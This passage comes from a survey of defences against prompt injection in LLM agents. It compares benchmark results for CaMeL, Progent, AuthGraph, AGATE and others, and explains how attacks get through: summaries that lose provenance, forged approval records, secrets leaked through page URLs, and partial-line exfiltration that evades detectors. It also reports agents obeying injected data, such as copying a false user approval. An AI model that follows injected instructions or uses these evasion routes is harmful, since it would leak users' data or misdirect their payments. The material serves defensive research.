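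A test with Mem0, an existing memory program that rewrites what it stores, is more convincing. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without a defence and in none with Louck's. The defence also allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same as the undefended agent. The labels survived because the software kept them in a separate record that Mem0 could not rewrite. Louck acknowledges that someone who takes over a trusted tool can still give false data a trusted label, and that the software may lose track of a value that the model pieces together from several fragments in its context.

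*ClawMMU* (2026) describes a stricter rule. New memory gets the lowest level of authority among its inputs, and the model counts as an input with the lowest possible level because injected text could steer what it writes. Only the owner can raise a note's authority, either directly or through an approval given in advance. This prevents injected text from gaining authority by being summarised, but an accurate summary of the user's instructions also has no authority until the user approves it.

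The record of where text came from can also be lost within a single session. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part, which is called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a user message, even though the summary could contain text from web pages and emails.

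Compaction creates a problem for defences that base permissions on what the user has said. Fei and colleagues tested one called Progent, which uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted actions. In one experiment, the user had stated an account for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one as plain data. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, but in none when it worked from the user's own words.

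The summarising models often flagged injected instructions as suspicious but rarely flagged false data. The summary's position also mattered. In an earlier experiment with a weaker summarising model, a summary in the user's position led Progent to name the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases. The same kind of summary changed none of the 28 policies when the software presented it as a tool result.

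Progent normally writes its policy once per session. The researchers changed it to write a new policy for each request, because with a fixed policy the agent completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when it got a new one. This change exposed Progent to the summaries. To fix this, they give the agent the summary but give Progent the user's original messages. In 40 attacked runs with this arrangement, the agent completed none of the attacker's actions.

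### Forged records

Fixing an entry's origin when it is written only helps if an attacker can't write to the record. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) tested their defence against an attacker who can. The defence hides high-risk tools from an agent until the agent's record of the task contains a required fact. For example, the email-sending tool stays hidden until the record includes "recipient_confirmed", which only trusted steps may add.

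The researchers ran 240 trials, using three wordings of an injection on each of 80 tasks. No attacks succeeded while the record was intact. When they let the injected text add the required entry, 25% of attacks succeeded, the same rate as against a simpler defence that didn't require authorization.

The 25% doesn't measure how often forgery would work in practice, because the agent was a script that always obeyed an injection if the tool was visible, and the successes match the 20 tasks that the researchers designed with a dangerous shortcut. The defence also controls access to tools instead of tracing parameters. Still, the experiment shows that a forged record can remove all the protection the authorization check added. Even the intact version has a questionable rule: reading an email can confirm its recipient from verified metadata, which may show who sent a message but not that the user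 wants to reply.

Agents can also forge a record unintentionally by copying a false one. Zhang and colleagues asked agents to merge events from an outside log, including a false record of user approval, into their own session history. Agents on two platforms, neither protected by AGATE, copied the false record, which they might mistake for real approval during a later task. AGATE would not accept such a record as permission, because it accepts approvals only from the software that runs the agent. It also ties each approval to the exact parameters the user saw. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

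Cryptography can make records much harder to forge. Fei and colleagues attach a message authentication code to each user message when it arrives. Software computes this tag from the message and a secret key that the agent's tools can't read. With tags alone, an attacker could still resubmit an old message with its genuine tag, or remove a message in which the user cancelled a payment. The software therefore also authenticates the order of the messages and checks how many there should be. If anything is wrong, it permits no actions, so an attacker can interrupt the agent's work but can't add permissions.

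All eight attacks that the researchers adapted to this design failed. However, the tag shows only that a message came through the user's channel, so if the user pastes in a stranger's email, its text counts as the user's own.

### Honest work that resembles an attack

The opposite mistake is to block a legitimate flow of data. Zhang and colleagues describe a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, an entry in the public directory that connects domain names to servers. If the value is a harmless checksum, this could be routine. If it's the server's API key, the agent has published a secret credential. In both cases, the data moves from a local file to a public record.

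They ran AGATE on 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and it denied at least one call in six of them. There were eight denials in total:

| Cause | Denials |
|---|---|
| The task legitimately reused text from a file | 5 |
| A read matched the name of an unrelated file | 2 |
| The transfer broke a rule that the operator had set | 1 |

The agent may still have completed some or all of the six tasks by another route after a denial, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure completion. The sample is also very small. Still, the most common cause is a problem for any defence of this kind, because people often use agents to take text from one file and put it somewhere else.

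Some false alarms are easy to remove. AGATE had been scanning the descriptions that agents attach to shell commands, which often repeat something the agent has just read but aren't sent anywhere. Restricting the scan to the fields that carry data eliminated four false denials in one round of tests. Comparing full file paths instead of names should prevent the two mistaken matches. Preventing the other five denials requires a policy that specifies which files the agent may reuse and where it may put their contents.

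Distrusting outside sources more strongly can make a system's answers much less accurate. The memory system that Karunanidhi tested ranks notes by how closely they match a question, with a penalty for untrusted ones. The default penalty made no detectable difference to the attack. A larger one raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% in a collection where most of the untrusted notes were harmless. In another collection, where the notes needed to answer the questions were untrusted, the larger penalty kept those notes out of the results for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

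The conference booking resembles that last collection because nearly everything the agent needs comes from outsiders. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of results that untrusted notes can occupy, rather than penalising each note, but has not built this.

### Better tracing or a decision about trust

Better tracing could prevent most of the failures in which a record is missing or wrong. Software can keep records of origins outside the agent's control, preserve them through summaries and saved notes, and authenticate the user's messages. It can also trace data to a field or passage instead of a whole tool result, which would stop some attacks on delegated choices and remove some false alarms.

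Private data can affect which page an agent opens without being copied into the call's parameters. Tracing can record this influence with a label on the agent's decision, but blocking every decision with that label would make the agent close to useless, so someone still has to decide how much a task may reveal.

Tracing cannot determine whether the flight company's database is correct or whether Lily's document deserves the user's trust. Even a perfect trace of the invitation would lead back to a file in /user/info, and the user would still have to decide whether everyone who can edit that file should be able to choose a collaborator. Tracing can inform that decision, for example by showing that a stranger added trustme@gmail.com to the file yesterday.

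## What published test results say about read calls

The attack success rates quoted so far are averages over many attacks, most of which end in a write call. A defence can therefore score well without protecting read calls. Papers also use different models, tasks and scoring rules, so their figures are hard to compare.

### How many attacks use a read call

Only one of AgentDojo's 69 tools, get_webpage, makes outbound reads. Shavit's replay of GPT-4o runs in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* roughly indicates how many attacks depend on it. When the audit stopped checking get_webpage, the attack success rate at the harmful step rose by 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.8). Without a defence, 45.7% of attacks succeeded, so a page request was the first harmful step in about one in twelve successful attacks.

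A defence that stopped every other attack but ignored page requests could therefore have an attack success rate of about 4%, which would look like a good result. AuthGraph's rate of 1% with the same model suggests that it stopped at least some of these attacks. If a defence scores 4% or 5%, readers can't tell from the average whether it stopped any of them.

Attacks that end with a local read are rarer still. About 22% of the first malicious calls that the audit flagged were local reads, but these usually prepared for another action. Shavit found a malicious write or external request in all but two of the successful attacks in the test set.

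AgentDyn's attacks also seem to aim mostly at changing or sending something. Wang and colleagues describe seven attacks that AuthGraph stopped in AgentDyn's shopping, GitHub and daily life settings. The attackers wanted to change a password, install an SSH key file, email out details of the user's inbox, star the wrong repository, delete a repository, buy an extra product and transfer money. All seven fit this pattern, although the SSH attack also fetches a file from a URL. The researchers chose these attacks as illustrations, not as a random sample of AgentDyn's 28 goals.

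The inbox attack shows how such tests can miss data leaks through read calls. The user had asked the agent to check a student account online and top it up. AuthGraph blocked the attacker's email because the plan didn't include sending one, but the plan did include a tool for browsing web pages. If the injection had told the agent to put the inbox details in a web address, the call would have used an authorized tool, and AuthGraph could have stopped it only if the planner had written a source policy for the URL.

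### CaMeL's scores in different papers

Several papers use CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading outside text, as a comparison. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) says CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later testers, including Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Defense Composer*, a study of combining several defences, got much lower utility.

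| Testers | Agent's model | Test cases | Attack success | Utility without attacks | Utility, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (AuthGraph) | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 0% | 53% | 79% |
| Wang and colleagues (AuthGraph) | GPT-4o | AgentDyn | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Wang and colleagues (AuthGraph) | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 0% | 48% | 73% |
| Sequeira and Iqbal | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 0.7% | 31.0% | – |
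| Wang, Ma and colleagues (AuthorityFlow) | Qwen3.6-27B | FactAuthBench | 0.69% | 43.75% | 90.28% |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues (AuthorityFlow) | GPT-4o | FactAuthBench | 2.08% | 39.58% | 81.94% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Part of AgentDojo | 0% | 30.0% | 80.0% |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. Even with the same model, GPT-4o, CaMeL's utility ranges from zero to 53%. It completed no tasks on AgentDyn, where every task requires the agent to revise its plan.

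The mix of tasks may also explain why Sequeira and Iqbal's figure of 31.0% is so much lower than the 48% that GPT-4o-mini achieved on AgentDojo. Their figure is an average over seven agents, four from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn. If CaMeL completed 48% of the tasks for the first four and none for the other three, the average would be 4 × 48% ÷ 7 ≈ 27%, which is close to 31.0%, so the two papers' results are probably more consistent than the headline figures suggest.

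The attacks also differ. In AgentDojo, an injected instruction usually tries to add a call, which CaMeL's fixed plan prevents. FactAuthBench's attacks only corrupt a value, so CaMeL relies on its policies to stop them. Wang, Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies switched on, and one attack in 144 succeeded with Qwen3.6-27B. Stricter policies would tend to lower both attack success and utility, so two papers that used different policies in effect tested different defences.

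The attack columns measure slightly different things. Sequeira and Iqbal report the share of attacks blocked, 99.3% for CaMeL, using a test set of attacks that had succeeded against an undefended agent. The other papers report the share of all attempted attacks that succeed. Suppose an undefended agent falls for 40% of attacks and a defence blocks 95% of those. The first method gives a block rate of 95%, while the second gives an attack success rate of 5% × 40% = 2%. Subtracting the block rate from 100% gives 5%, which would make the same defence look less than half as good.

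For these reasons, the figures don't support a ranking. They do support the conclusion that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in these benchmarks and makes the agent much less useful. They don't show how well it protects page requests.

### Cases and calls that the scores leave out

AuthGraph's AgentDyn scores leave out the two failures in which the user had chosen to trust the altered source. This matters for read calls because in both cases a lookup returned a bad value. Wang and colleagues describe the failures as two of 60 samples. If the attack success rate is calculated over the same 60, counting the two failures would raise it from 2% to about 5%. If it is calculated over all 560 of AgentDyn's task-attack combinations, the rate would barely change.

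Agent-Sentry's scores come from replaying recorded runs. Replay makes comparisons consistent, but it can't show what an agent would do after a block, when it might find another way to finish the task or carry out the attack. Sequeira and Iqbal define utility as the share of already successful runs that the defence allows. If an undefended agent completes 70% of tasks, a defence with 90% utility leaves the user with 63% of tasks completed. CaMeL had to run live because it replaces the agent's normal loop, so its 31.0% isn't directly comparable with Agent-Sentry's replay figures.

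Both papers exclude attacks that affect only the agent's answer. Sequeira and Iqbal give the example of a phishing link in a reply. The exclusion also covers leaks through an image in the answer, as in Superhuman. An agent could be completely vulnerable to such leaks and still have an attack success rate of zero.

Chen and colleagues use a broader measure alongside attack success. It counts an attacked run if the attacker's exact goal succeeds or the agent calls any tool that can change something. This can reveal partial attacks, but it treats every tool whose name begins with "get_", "read_", "list_" or "search_" as read-only. That includes get_webpage, so a page request that leaked data would count only if it achieved the attacker's exact goal.

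The broader measure also counts writes that the user asked for. The undefended agent scored 53.9% on it, although only 13.3% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL scored 0%, so the agent made no state-changing call in any attacked run. Taken literally, that means it completed none of the user's tasks that required one in those runs, so its score isn't obviously better than a higher score from an agent that completed them.

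### Progent and an attacker who knows the defence

Published attacks are usually older than the defences they are used to test, so a low attack success rate may only show that a defence handles familiar attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to twelve earlier defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Those defences relied on recognising malicious text or training the model to ignore it. Progent instead checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions, which should be harder to defeat with clever wording.

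To test this, Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They compared a standard attack with one they wrote to exploit Progent's design, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
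| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. The researchers suspect that the changes meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instruction. If so, the 2.6% partly reflects a weak attack. The agent ignored the workspace injections even without a defence, so those results lower every average but aren't evidence about Progent. Without workspace, the averages are 38.7% for the undefended agent, 6.4% for Progent and 4.0% for Progent under the adaptive attack.

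The test also used only eight user tasks per setting, left out travel because the model kept getting stuck in long loops, and tried only one adaptive attack by hand. The same small model wrote Progent's policies, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks, so they can't show how Progent would do on other tasks. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

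The researchers did not try an attack that uses only tools the agent already has permission to call. This is the most important missing test for read calls, because if the task requires web access, an attacker may not need a new permission to leak data through a page request.

Other defences have done worse against adaptive attacks. Chen and colleagues combined markers around outside text with a filter that removes unneeded tools. Against this combination, 0.4% of standard attacks succeeded, compared with 8% of attacks written specifically for it.

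### Results for newer models

Newer models often resist the standard injections without a defence. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 0.8% of attacks (two of 240) succeeded against undefended DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 12.5% succeeded against Qwen-Max. GPT-5.2 followed none of the 20 injections in Shavit's pilot, but a model that follows 14% of injections would still have about a 5% chance of following none of 20. When so few attacks succeed against an undefended agent, the benchmark can show little about how well a defence works.

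Newer agents don't necessarily handle lookups safely. Undefended Qwen3.6-27B used the attacker's value in 93% of FactAuthBench's attacks, compared with 58% for the much older GPT-4o. Resisting injected instructions may not help much when the attacker only needs the agent to accept a false account number as correct.

Most benchmarks also give the attacker only one attempt per case. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attack success rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Someone who can post many web pages or send many emails gets more than one attempt. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these models, so the figures may not apply directly to them.

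### What the defences cost to run

Two papers timed some of the same defences. Wang and colleagues measured time and tokens per AgentDojo task, and Sequeira and Iqbal measured time per run on their own tests.

| Defence | Time per task, AuthGraph paper | Tokens relative to no defence, AuthGraph paper | Time per run, Agent-Sentry paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 1.0 | – |
| Tool filter | 7.0 s | 0.9 | – |
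| Progent | 8.5 s | 2.9 | 4.3 s |
| AuthGraph | 9.9 s | 4.2 | – |
| Agent-Sentry | – | – | 4.3–5.5 s |
| CaMeL | 49.0 s | 7.2 | 26.6 s |

The two papers' absolute times differ by about a factor of two, but in both, CaMeL took around six times as long as Progent. Token counts vary more. CaMeL used 4.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent in Chen and colleagues' tests, while its developers reported about 2.8 times as many. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. That is hard to reconcile with the modest overhead in the table, although calls and tokens are different units and their small agent may have triggered more policy updates.

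Delay is a poor reason to exempt outbound reads from a check written in ordinary code, because Shavit's audit takes only microseconds per call. Delay matters more when a language model makes the decision. Agent-Sentry's judge takes about 1.2 seconds per call, so judging every request by an agent that opened 50 pages would add about a minute. The tool filter adds the least overhead, and it can remove the page tool from tasks that don't need it. But it worked far better on AgentDojo, where GPT-4o kept 66% utility, than on AgentDyn, where utility fell to 5%.

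### Measuring what reaches the server

A test of outbound reads should check what data reaches the receiving server. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) did this in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* for a coding agent that uploads reports. Uploading is a write call, but it can leak data in the same way. They placed a unique marker in a secret file and searched for it in the requests their own servers received. This let them measure leaks without relying on the defence's log of what it had blocked.

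In the main tests, which covered 410 runs, a sandbox without network access prevented all observed harm but also stopped legitimate uploads. The agent completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second. When the researchers added a component that forwarded requests to an approved address, uploads worked again, but so did the theft of secrets, because the component checked only the destination of each request and not its contents.

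Adding a check for complete lines from the secret file preserved all the harmless work, but two attacks got past it by sending a secret value without the rest of its line. In a separate set of 72 runs, the researchers' detector missed three leaks, which they found only by decoding the received data afterwards. A benchmark for page requests would have the same difficulty detecting leaks, because an agent can encode a secret in a URL in many ways.
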